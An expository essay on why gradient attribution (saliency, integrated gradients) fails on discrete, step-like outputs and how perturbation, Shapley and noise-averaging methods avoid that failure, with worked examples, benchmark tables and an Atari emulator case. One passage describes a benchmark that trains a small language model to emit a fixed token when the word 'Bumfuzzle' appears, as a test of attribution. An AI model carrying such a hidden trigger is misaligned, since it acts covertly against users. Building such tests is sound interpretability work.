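# Why gradient-based attribution fails on discrete outputs, and how perturbation methods avoid the failure

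## What attribution asks of a derivative, and which outputs have none

Attribution is the study of what a system's output depended on. An attribution method takes one output, such as the label "goldfinch" that an image classifier gave to a photograph, and scores each input, here each pixel, by how much the output depended on it. Some methods score internal components, such as single neurons, in the same way. Most of this work concerns neural networks, whose behaviour follows from millions of numerical parameters that nobody can interpret directly.

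Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, give several reasons for wanting such explanations, including the risk that undetected faults in some systems will cause deaths or financial losses, and European data-protection law, which lets people contest automated decisions about them. Attribution also helps with debugging. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, scored the atoms of a molecule for a network that predicts chemical activity, and noticed that atoms with quite different neighbours got identical scores. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully mix the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

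### Slopes, averaged slopes and subtraction

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a linear model to show the difference between an input's derivative and its contribution to the output. The model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, give the effect of one more dollar in each investment, so the second ranks higher. But if the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second only 10,000, which reverses the ranking. Each contribution is the derivative multiplied by the amount invested. This calculation is simple in a linear model because the slope is the same everywhere, but in a neural network the slope varies from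 point to point, so the result depends heavily on where the slope is measured.

*Saliency* is attribution by the slope at the actual input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought it to deep image classifiers. For an image $I_0$ and a class $c$ they computed

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

where $S_c(I)$ is the network's score for class $c$. Very near $I_0$ the network behaves like a linear model with coefficients $w$, and a pixel with a large coefficient needs little change to move the score a lot. They took the magnitude of each coefficient (the largest across the colour channels) and drew the result as a map. Saliency is cheap: a single backward pass, in which software applies the chain rule from the output back to the inputs, yields the coefficients of all the pixels at once.

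*Integrated gradients* (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the slope over a journey instead of reading it at the destination. The journey starts from a *baseline* $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image, and runs in a straight line to the actual input $x$. The score of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

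that is, the change in the input times the average derivative along the way. In practice a computer replaces the integral by a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points usually enough.

IG owes much of its appeal to *completeness*, the property that its scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) give a short proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the output at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. By the chain rule, the slope of $g$ is the sum over all inputs of the partial derivative times $(x_i - x'_i)$. Integrating that slope from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the IG scores, and by the fundamental theorem of calculus it also gives $g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x')$. The theorem requires that the slope account for all of the function's change,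 so Sarpong and Commey include differentiability along the line from $x'$ to $x$ among their assumptions.

The choice of baseline changes the attribution. Sarpong and Commey take $F = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), IG attributes half the output to each input. With a baseline of (1, 0), it attributes all of the output to the second input, since only that input differs from the baseline. Both answers are valid, but they compare the output with different reference points. Some baselines are bad, however. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes a medical model and a patient whose blood sugar is zero, which would be fatal. With an all-zero baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for blood sugar, so blood sugar gets a score of zero.

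A *perturbation method* does not need a slope. The simplest version is to remove a single input, run the system again and subtract the new output from the old. Ancona and colleagues call this Occlusion-1 and write it as $S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_i=0]})$, with zero as the baseline. They also note that, for a differentiable network, this difference equals $x_i$ times the average derivative as that input moves from zero to its actual value. Perturbation and IG are therefore closely related on smooth functions, and they agree exactly on a linear model with a zero baseline.

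Perturbation can be slow. Testing 10,000 inputs one at a time takes 10,001 runs of the network, and Ancona and colleagues cite a method that could take hours on a single image. The scores also may not sum to the change in output they are meant to explain. In the product example, removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so each input scores 1 and the total is twice the actual change.

### Outputs that move in jumps

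Gradient-based attribution assumes that an output can change by a small amount, but many outputs can only jump from one value to another. A games console draws a figure at column 80 or column 81 of the screen, never in between. A classifier names one category, a language model emits one word, and a robot's trial counts as a success or a failure. These are *discrete outputs*, and the computation behind each one includes a *discretising step*, which turns continuous quantities into separate values.

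Rounding is the most familiar such step. Suppose a program computes a position as $40 + 10u$ and rounds it to the nearest column. With $u = 4.03$, the position is 80.3 and the column is 80. Raising $u$ to 4.04 moves the position to 80.4 but leaves the column at 80. The chain rule multiplies the derivative of the position with respect to $u$, which is 10, by the derivative of the rounding, which is zero, so the product is zero no matter how strongly the position depends on $u$. A pass/fail test behaves the same way. If a robot succeeds whenever it sets a cup down within two centimetres of a mark, it passes whether the cup is 1.2 or 1.3 centimetres away.

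Picking the largest of several scores produces both a value and a position. Among 3, 7 and 5, the largest *value* is 7, and it has a derivative because raising the 7 by 0.1 raises the result by 0.1. The *position* of the largest value is 2, and no small change to any of the numbers will move it. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026), which describes a version of the old games console built to let derivatives through, makes the same distinction. When the machine selects among values, the derivative can follow the selected value. But the column where the machine places a figure is an index, and recording which option won does not give an index a derivative.

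Table lookup has the same split. *Lngram* (2026) describes a memory for language models in which a hard threshold turns continuous numbers into bits, the bits form symbols, and the symbols form the address of a table entry. The entries can receive exact derivatives, but the numbers that determine the address cannot, because the retrieved result is a piecewise constant function of them, "whose gradient is zero almost everywhere". The gradient is the list of derivatives with respect to all the inputs, and "almost everywhere" excludes the thresholds, where the function jumps and has no derivative. Derivative-based scores therefore vanish even for inputs that determine the output, which is called the *zero-gradient problem*.

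### Saturation, flatness and a cut graph

People often confuse the zero-gradient problem with two other reasons for a missing or negligible derivative, but the remedies differ.

The function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ is an example of saturation. Its output rises by 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and 0.632 of that rise occurs by $x = 0.2$. The derivative, $5e^{-5x}$, falls from 5 at $x = 0$ to 0.034 at $x = 1$, which is small but not zero. Saliency at $x = 1$ therefore understates the input's contribution by a factor of about thirty. IG with a baseline of 0 includes the larger slopes at lower $x$ and returns 0.993, as completeness requires. In practice, IG is approximated by a numerical sum. Twenty evenly spaced points, each taken at the far end of its interval, give 0.874, and 300 points give 0.985. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore advise checking the total and adding points until it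 is close to the change in output.

Trained networks do look like this. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots an image classifier's output on a series of pictures that brighten from the baseline to the photograph, and the curve climbs at once and then flattens. In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) give an example where the score went from 0 to 7.2 within the first fifth of the path. They argue that slopes from the long flat remainder add noise to IG's maps, and propose weighting each slope by how fast the output is changing there. On ImageNet photographs this beat plain IG on standard tests that delete or insert the highest-scoring pixels. They also claim that the method keeps completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to the change in output, but this seems to be wrong, since on $1 - e^{-5x}$ their formula gives 2.5 rather than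 0.993. The two methods differ in how they weight slopes, and in these examples the slopes exist.

A function is flat where its derivative is exactly zero, and flatness alone does not make IG fail. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function climbs steadily from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. At the input $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so saliency is zero. Along the path from 0 to 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is a half. IG multiplies this average by the change in the input, which is 2, and returns the correct score of 1. Zhang and colleagues call a very similar function "saturated", a common term that covers both tiny and zero derivatives. For IG, the important distinction is whether the function has a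 slope anywhere between the baseline and the input that accounts for the change in output.

An attribution can be zero because the output did not change. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) considers $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at the input (0, 0), well inside the region where the function is zero. Saliency is zero there, and so is IG if its path stays inside the region. The paper counts this as a failure of both methods because a large enough change to the input would change the output. But the output is the same at both ends of such a path, so zero is the correct total for IG. A baseline where the function is nonzero would give a different total.

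Gradient-based attribution misses a jump in the output. Let $f$ be 0 below $x = 0.5$ and 1 above it. The output rises by 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and subtracting $f(0)$ from $f(1)$ gives that full difference. But the derivative is zero on both sides of the jump, so averaging it along a path gives zero however many points one takes. Completeness, which requires attributions to sum to the change in output, therefore fails. This doesn't contradict the completeness theorem of Sundararajan and colleagues. Their main text asks only that the function be differentiable almost everywhere, which a step function is, but a footnote adds that it must be continuous everywhere, which rules the step out. Networks built from ReLUs meet the condition because they have only kinks, where the slope changes abruptly but the value does not.

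Cutting the computation graph removes the derivative, whatever the shape of the function. Software for neural networks computes derivatives by recording each operation in a graph and then working backwards through the record. If a calculation passes through a program that keeps no such record, the software has no derivative to return. Programmers sometimes cut the graph on purpose. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* uses a stop-gradient operator, which passes a number forward unchanged and blocks the derivative on the way back. When the operator is applied to $5x$, the output still rises by 5 for every unit of $x$, but the software treats it as a constant.

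The three cases may be hard to tell apart, especially when a program replaces a missing derivative with zero. Nudging the input usually distinguishes them. On the exponential curve, moving $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the output by about 0.003, in line with the small derivative. With the cut connection, the output moves by the full 0.5 even though the software reports a missing or zero derivative, and restoring the connection restores the derivative. With a step, small nudges don't change the output until one crosses the threshold. Restoring a connection would not help, because a complete graph would correctly return zero.

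### What a classifier's saliency map is a map of

Image classifiers output discrete categories, but saliency maps have worked for them since 2013 because the derivative is taken of a continuous quantity computed before the category is chosen. A classifier first computes a raw score for each option, its *logit*. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the system picks the largest. Logits and probabilities are both continuous, so either can be differentiated. Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the unnormalised class scores, which are logits. Sarpong and Commey likewise define the function under study, for a problem with several classes, as the logit of one class. Sundararajan and colleagues used probabilities for a translation system, whose output is words. They attributed the probability of each output word and found that the German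 "und" traced mostly to the English "and". Probabilities do, however, saturate as they approach 1, which causes a separate problem. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) works out this problem for the usual training loss.

A logit is an imperfect substitute for the category. Suppose a classifier has one input $x$, a "cat" logit of $2x$ and a "dog" logit of $1 + x$, so the label switches from dog to cat at $x = 1$. At $x = 3$ the logits are 6 and 4, and the label is cat. The cat logit has a derivative of 2, and IG from a baseline of 0 gives it a score of 6. The label has a derivative of zero, although removing the input would change it to dog. At $x = 0.5$ the logits are 1 and 1.5, and the label is dog, as it is at the baseline. IG still gives the cat logit a score of 1, which correctly measures the change in the logit even though the input has not changed the label.

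The difference between a classifier's score and its final label may not matter much for a photograph of a goldfinch, since someone who wants to know which pixels look like a goldfinch is asking about the score anyway. It matters more when people care about the discrete result, such as the column where a figure appears, the word a model wrote, or whether the robot succeeded. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) observes that standard methods, including perturbation methods, explain a single number derived from the network's output. A perturbation method can use the final result as that number, because it subtracts one result from another, and this works even when the result jumps. A gradient method has to use a number computed before the discretising step or replace that step with a smooth substitute.

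## Step functions worked by hand, and a benchmark of discontinuous models

Consider a program that draws a figure on a screen and takes two settings, $u$ and $v$. It adds them with different weights and rounds the result down to a whole column number:

$$F(u,v) = \lfloor 4u + 0.5v + 0.6 \rfloor$$

With both settings at 1, the sum is 5.1 and the figure appears in column 5. With both at 0, the sum is 0.6 and the figure appears in column 0. If the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), an attribution has five columns of movement to divide between $u$ and $v$.

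Saliency scores each setting zero, because a small enough change to either one leaves the sum between 5 and 6. On IG's straight line from the baseline to the input, both settings equal $\alpha$ and the sum is $4.5\alpha + 0.6$. The sum reaches a whole number at $\alpha$ = 0.089, 0.311, 0.533, 0.756 and 0.978, and the column rises by one each time. Between these points both derivatives are zero, so IG also scores both settings zero.

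Removing one setting at a time gives sensible scores. Setting $u$ to 0 lowers the sum to 1.1 and moves the figure from column 5 to column 1, so $u$ scores 4. Setting $v$ to 0 lowers the sum to 4.6 and moves the figure from column 5 to column 4, so $v$ scores 1. The scores add up to 5, and computing them took three runs of the program.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of players, gives the same result. It starts with every input at the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and credits each input with the change in output at its own switch. It then averages over all possible orders. If $u$ goes first, the column rises from 0 to 4, and $v$ takes it to 5. If $v$ goes first, the column rises from 0 to 1, and $u$ takes it to 5. Either way, $u$ contributes 4 and $v$ contributes 1. For $n$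 inputs, the score of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big)$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs and $F(S)$ is the output when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Shapley values and IG can both be computed along paths from the baseline to the input. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) treats each Shapley ordering of the inputs as a path that moves along one axis at a time. Only one input changes on each stretch, so its contribution there is the output at the end minus the output at the start. IG follows the diagonal, where all the inputs change together, so it needs derivatives to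 separate their contributions.

### Why the derivatives do not add up

Integrating a derivative recovers a change by cutting the path into short pieces and adding up slope times length. On a smooth stretch, this sum approaches the actual change as the pieces get shorter. But across a piece that contains one of the five crossings, the column changes by 1 while slope times length is 0, however short the piece is. The entire change of 5 happens at five isolated points, which have no length and so contribute nothing to the integral.

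Completeness therefore depends on the continuity condition in the footnote of Sundararajan and colleagues, which was missing from an earlier version of their paper. The earlier footnote requires only that the partial derivatives be integrable and that any discontinuities lie in a set of measure zero, meaning points that take up no length or area. The column function meets this condition because its partial derivatives are zero except on a few lines where they may not exist. Its IG scores should therefore add up to 5 under the earlier wording.

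Later corrections to the IG paper concern other matters. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn showed that one of the IG paper's uniqueness claims is false. Sundararajan and colleagues had argued that only methods that, like IG, add up derivatives along a path satisfy a certain list of axioms. They relied on a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, where a larger demand never lowers the total cost. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so the theorem doesn't carry over, and Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom to restore a version of the claim. They kept completeness and derived it from the fundamental theorem for line integrals.

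IG can also fail on continuous functions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The function is continuous and has derivatives almost everywhere in the plane, but its kink lies along the line $x_1 = x_2$, which is the path IG follows. The partial derivatives therefore exist nowhere on the path, and IG is undefined. IG needs the derivatives to exist along almost all of the path, and even then it can fail in unusual cases such as the Cantor function, which climbs continuously from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere. Networks built from ReLUs don't behave like the Cantor function, so in practice jumps are the main obstacle.

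Higher derivatives don't help with a jump, because a step function's second derivative is zero wherever its first derivative is. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* adds second derivatives to catch influence that the first derivative misses, which is reasonable on a smooth curve. HETA also hides one word at a time and measures the change in the model's predictions, which could register a jump because hiding a word makes a finite change to the input.

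### Crediting the jumps separately

*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019) keeps IG and adds the missing jumps by hand. Merrill, Ward and colleagues developed the method for loan decisions in the United States, which lenders have to explain. Lending models often contain decision trees, which compare one input at a time with a threshold. Their output is a step function, so plain IG cannot explain it.

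Merrill and colleagues split the model's output along the path into a continuous part and a step function. They apply ordinary IG to the continuous part, then find every point where the path crosses a threshold. If a crossing involves a single input, they attribute the whole jump to that input. If the path passes through a corner where the thresholds of several inputs meet, they divide the jump among those inputs by the Shapley formula, using the model's values in the regions around the corner.

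The column function falls outside their theorem. Its jumps lie on slanted lines, such as $4u + 0.5v = 4.4$, where both settings matter, and their proof covers only boundaries at right angles to an axis. For other boundaries, they suggest assigning the credit along the perpendicular. For the column function, this amounts to replacing the rounding with increasingly steep smooth staircases and taking the limit of their IG scores. Each staircase depends on the settings only through $4u + 0.5v$, so its derivatives with respect to $u$ and $v$ always have a ratio of 8 to 1. By completeness, the scores sum to a total that tends to 5, so in the limit they are 4.44 for $u$ and 0.56 for $v$.

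These scores and the removal scores of 4 and 1 both add up to the right total, but they divide it differently. Merrill and colleagues point out that another sequence of smooth functions could produce yet another division, so the size of a jump doesn't determine how to divide it among the inputs. Their method also requires knowing where the jumps are. A program can read the thresholds off a decision tree, but a game or a simulated robot has no list of thresholds to read.

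### How large a change is large enough

Removal works because it makes a finite change, and the size of the change matters. The table shows the effect of lowering $v$ from 1 by different amounts while $u$ stays at 1.

| Cut in $v$ | Sum before rounding | Column |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.10 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 5.05 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 5.00 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 4.95 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 4.60 | 4 |

A cut of 0.1 does not move the figure, and any cut above 0.2, up to complete removal, moves it by one column. A perturbation method whose step is too small therefore fails in the same way as saliency. The other setting is closer to its threshold, so any cut in $u$ above 0.025 moves the figure. A cut of 0.1 moves it by one column, and full removal moves it by four.

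The direction of the change also matters. Lowering $v$ by 0.3 changes the figure, but raising it by 0.3 does nothing, because $v$ would have to rise by 1.8 to bring the sum up to 6. The effect of a small change depends on how far the input is from the next threshold. Dividing the change in output by the step to get a slope makes little sense, because a cut of 0.2 would give a slope of 0, a cut of 0.21 a slope of 4.8, and a cut of 1 a slope of 1. It is better to report the change in output together with the change in input that produced it.

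Even with complete removal, the score depends partly on where the threshold falls. If the constant is 0.2 instead of 0.6, the sum at (1, 1) is 4.7 with $v$ and 4.2 without it. Both round down to 4, so $v$ scores 0. It still shifts the underlying position by half a column, but the figure can only move by whole columns. Averaged over all constants between 0 and 1, the score of $v$ is 0.5, so a score of 1 is correct for the figure's actual column but is not the typical effect of $v$.

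### The gradient of an average

Random noise can apply many step sizes at once, but the order of operations matters. SmoothGrad, proposed by Smilkov and colleagues in 2017, adds noise to the input many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the gradients. This can steady an attribution map when gradients fluctuate sharply from point to point. It can't help with a step function, because the average is zero unless a noisy copy lands exactly on a threshold, which has probability zero. Lundstrom and colleagues describe the same remedy applied to IG, and on the column function that average would also be zero.

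The alternative is to average the outputs first and then differentiate. Let $e$ be a random number from the standard normal distribution, and let $s$ set the width of the noise. The averaged output is

$$f_s(x) = E\big[f(x + se)\big] = \int f(y)\,\frac{1}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{y-x}{s}\right)dy$$

where $E$ denotes the average over the noise and $\varphi$ is the bell curve of the normal distribution. In the integral, $x$ appears only inside the bell curve, which is smooth, so the derivative with respect to $x$ never touches $f$. Differentiating $\varphi\big((y-x)/s\big)$ multiplies it by $(y-x)/s^2$. Since $y = x + se$, this factor equals $e/s$, and the result is

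$$f_s'(x) = \frac{E\big[f(x + se)\,e\big]}{s}$$

The right-hand side contains only outputs and known random numbers, so a computer can estimate it by running the system on noisy inputs, multiplying each output by the noise that went in, averaging, and dividing by $s$. Because $e$ averages to zero, subtracting $f(x)$ from every output leaves the expected result unchanged. The formula then multiplies each change in output by the change in input that caused it, so this is a perturbation method even though it produces a gradient.

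For a step function that is 0 below zero and 1 from zero upward, with $x = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, a noisy copy of $x$ lands on the upper side with probability 0.691, so the averaged output is 0.691. Its derivative is the height of the bell curve at 0.5, which is 0.352. Moving $x$ to 0.6 raises the averaged output by 0.034 to 0.726, a slope of about 0.34, which is close to that derivative. The average of the gradients at the noisy copies is exactly zero. For a continuous network of ReLUs, averaging the gradients gives the same result as differentiating the averaged output, but a jump breaks this equality.

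The noise width plays the role of the step size. With independent noise on both settings, the average of the column function has the following gradient at (1, 1).

| Noise width $s$ | Score of $u$ | Score of $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.82 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 4.26 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.50 |

Very narrow noise almost never reaches a threshold, so the scores vanish. Wide noise spreads over many columns, so the rounding averages out and the scores approach 4 and 0.5, the coefficients inside the brackets. These scores describe the program's behavior around the input well, but they differ from the result that removal gave for the column itself. The ratio between the two scores stays at 8 to 1 at every width.

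Estimating scores with noise also takes many runs. With $s = 1$ and $f(x)$ subtracted, a thousand runs still leave a standard error of about 0.13 on $v$'s score of 0.5. Most of this error comes from the noise in $u$, which changes the figure much more than $v$ does. Removal needed three runs and had no sampling error. In a system with thousands of inputs, noise may compare better because each run perturbs every input at once, but the noise from all the other inputs then also obscures each input's score. Other remedies, such as straight-through estimators and soft selection, give the step inside the program a made-up or smooth derivative, which requires access to the program's code.

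### Inputs that can replace each other

Lowering the weight of $u$ from 4 to 0.5 exposes a weakness in removal. The column function becomes $\lfloor 0.5u + 0.5v + 0.6 \rfloor$, and the sum inside the floor is 1.6 with both settings on, 1.1 with one on, and 0.6 with neither. The column is therefore 1 if $u$ or $v$ is on, and 0 if both are off. Starting from (1, 1), removing either setting alone leaves the figure in column 1, so both score zero, even though removing both moves it to column 0.

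The same thing happens with any "a or b" rule, such as an alarm that sounds when either of two smoke detectors goes off. If both have gone off, disconnecting one has no effect. Shapley values handle this case by averaging over both orders in which the detectors could switch on. In each order, the first detector sets off the alarm and gets all the credit, and the second adds nothing, so each gets one half on average. With ten redundant detectors, each would get a tenth.

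I think neither answer is simply wrong.

A score of zero correctly predicts the effect of disconnecting one detector, which an engineer planning maintenance needs to know. A score of one half divides responsibility for the alarm, but it would mislead anyone who read it as the effect of disconnecting a single detector. The earlier product example has the opposite problem, since removal gives the two inputs too much total credit.

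Shapley values and IG can also disagree for reasons unrelated to discreteness, even where both are well defined. Sundararajan and colleagues use the continuous function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Because $x_1$ is smaller all along the straight path, IG attributes the entire change of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. For Shapley values, switching on either input alone leaves the minimum at 0, so the input switched on second receives the full change. Averaged over both orders, each input receives one half.

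Considering combinations of inputs is expensive. Removing $n$ inputs one at a time costs $n + 1$ runs, while exact Shapley values require a run for each of the $2^n$ subsets:

| Inputs | Runs for single removals | Runs for all subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 31 | 1,073,741,824 |

Removing inputs in pairs is a compromise. It takes 435 extra runs for 30 inputs and detects redundancy between two inputs, but it misses three inputs that can all stand in for one another. The usual shortcut for Shapley values is to sample orders of the inputs at random. For 30 inputs, a hundred orders take about 3,000 runs, and the resulting scores have sampling error.

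Removing an input also requires choosing what replaces it. Merrill and colleagues stress that a model's function alone doesn't determine its Shapley values, because the function doesn't define what an absent input means. Sarpong and Commey distinguish several conventions. One substitutes a fixed reference value, as the column example does with zero. Another averages over values drawn from a reference population, and a third averages over values that are plausible given the remaining inputs. For a loan applicant with a high income and a high rent, drawing a new income from the whole population would often produce someone who couldn't pay the rent. Drawing only from people with similar rents avoids this, but requires a model of how the inputs are related.

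Unnatural combinations matter because a trained model may behave erratically on them. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this objection to tests that delete pixels, since a classifier's score may drop merely because no such image appeared in its training data. Ward and colleagues make a similar argument against Shapley values, whose paths run through mixtures of baseline and actual values. In their experiments with varying amounts of missing data, Shapley values gave less consistent attributions than a single straight path, which they say usually stays closer to the training data. They work at the company that developed Generalized Integrated Gradients. A straight path can also pass through odd inputs, such as a photograph at a tenth of its brightness. The column program doesn't have this problem, since any pair of settings is a legitimate input.

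### A benchmark with kinks instead of jumps

Worked examples show what must happen, but not how often it happens in the software people use. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of small models with known behaviour, patterned on software unit tests. Its abstract lists "discontinuous outputs" among the behaviours it covers, but the closest test, Shattered Gradients, has a discontinuous slope rather than a discontinuous output.

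Lee and colleagues use $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 100)$ as an example. At $x = 99.9$ the output and slope are both 0. At $x = 100.1$ the output is 0.1 and the slope is 1. The output has barely changed, but a method that multiplies the slope by the input changes its score from 0 to 100.1. The test has no correct attributions to compare with. Its metric, SensitivityMax, measures how much the scores change when the input changes slightly, with lower values being better. A method that returned zero for every input would score perfectly, so saliency on a step function would pass.

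The benchmark compares seven methods on hand-built networks and on trained networks with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, using 1,000 test points and five repetitions. Three methods use gradients or something like them: IG, input × gradient, and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network. The other four perturb the inputs. Shapley sampling averages over random orders, KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model, and two versions of LIME fit a linear model to the outputs for inputs near the original. The benchmark does not include saliency or plain one-at-a-time removal. The table gives the average results for four of the tests. Lower is better in all four, and the numbers are mean squared errors except for Shattered Gradients.

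| Method | Shattered Gradients, hand-built | Shattered Gradients, trained | Conflicting Features, hand-built | Conflicting Features, trained | Feature Interaction, hand-built | Boolean OR, hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 1.896 | 17.943 | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input × gradient | 1.896 | 96.579 | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 3.287 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.896 | 17.510 | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
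| Shapley sampling | 0.825 | 0.999 | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 2.089 | 4.652 | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.352 |
| LIME, linear | 1.972 | 55.196 | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.064 |
| LIME, lasso | 2.796 | 2.825 | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.059 |

Shapley sampling was the steadiest method on Shattered Gradients for both kinds of network, but not all perturbation methods were steady. On the hand-built networks, KernelSHAP and both versions of LIME did worse than IG. On the trained networks, linear LIME did worse than every method except input × gradient. Fitting a linear model to a nonlinear function seems to cause problems of its own.

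Conflicting Features comes closer to the zero-gradient problem. Each continuous input has a partner that can cancel its effect. In the hand-built networks, this cancellation pushes the hidden layer's gradients to zero, so the gradient-based methods give zero to both inputs. Shapley sampling had less than a third of their error, because some of its orders switch on the continuous input before the partner that cancels it. On the trained networks this advantage disappeared, and IG was slightly ahead. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish completely. The zeros in this test come from the flat part of a ReLU, and the output has no jump.

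How the benchmark defines correct answers also affects the ranking. Lee and colleagues derived most of them by removing inputs, in a fixed order where two inputs interact. In Feature Interaction, a category of 0 or 1 sets the weight of a continuous input, and the benchmark's answer comes from removing the continuous input first, which gives it the whole effect. Shapley values divide the category-dependent part of the effect between the two inputs, so even exact Shapley values would count as an error. The gap between 0.073 for Shapley sampling and 0.000 for IG is therefore partly a difference of convention.

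Boolean OR is the alarm example with ten inputs, coded as +1 for true and −1 for false. When the answer is true, the benchmark divides the change equally among the true inputs, as Shapley values would. IG scored a perfect 0.000. On a step function, IG would have returned zero for every input, and the correct scores are not zero, so the network must have slopes between the yes and no cases, where no test data fall. A function that takes only two values on the test data causes the zero-gradient problem only if it also jumps between them.

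Removal won most clearly on the benchmark's text test. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to answer with one particular token whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", and checked how much of the attribution fell on that word. For the version of the model with the more reliable trigger, removing one piece of text at a time scored a perfect 1.000. Shapley sampling scored 0.669, LIME 0.367, KernelSHAP 0.135 and IG 0.040. For a milder version that kept more of the model's general ability, every method scored below 0.08, with removal first and IG last again. Shapley sampling was so slow that they ran it on 100 prompts instead of 1,000.

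Lee and colleagues attribute IG's poor result to the input. IG follows a straight line between the numerical codes of two tokens, and the points in between correspond to no word. The output is a less likely cause. If IG had differentiated the chosen token itself, every score would have been zero, but the scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.239 for the reliable version.

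## The joystick and the cannon in an Atari emulator

Complete programs can produce the same kind of output as the one-line column function. For *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, published in June 2026, Andreas Maier, Siming Bayer and Patrick Krauss rebuilt the Atari 2600, a home games console from 1977, as differentiable software. They ran the original *Space Invaders* on it and differentiated the picture with respect to the joystick. Pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon right, but the plain gradient was zero at every pixel.

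### A machine with a known mechanism

This zero is easy to recognise as wrong because anyone who has played the game knows what the joystick does. Most attributions are much harder to check. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 46 claims that researchers had drawn from saliency maps of game-playing programs, and found more direct experimental evidence for only three. Attributions for a deep network can't be checked against a known correct explanation, as they can for a decision tree, but a decision tree is so simple that the explanation is more or less the tree itself. Maier and colleagues wanted a system complicated enough to mislead an attribution method and documented well enough for people to spot the mistake.

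The idea came from neuroscience. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording treated the MOS 6502 microprocessor as if it were a brain and used the field's standard methods to try to work out how it computes. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) puts the chip at about 3,510 transistors and lists some of the methods. Lesion maps record what stops working when a part is disabled, tuning curves plot a part's activity against some variable, and Granger causality tests whether one part's past activity helps to predict another's. Jonas and Kording had complete data on a chip that engineers already understood, but the analyses produced patterns that looked meaningful without revealing how the chip is organised.

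Maier and colleagues conclude that the methods were lacking, and that researchers should test them on systems they already understand. *The Giant Hippocampus* argues that the problem was the lack of a prior theory about what each structure does, and extends this criticism to current tools for studying neural networks, including some that intervene on a network's internal activity. Lesioning is a perturbation method, so the 2017 study is a warning about perturbation as well as gradients. An experimenter can correctly learn that a game needs a certain transistor and still not know how the chip runs the game. Attribution has the more modest aim of finding what an output depended on, and anyone can check the result on a known machine.

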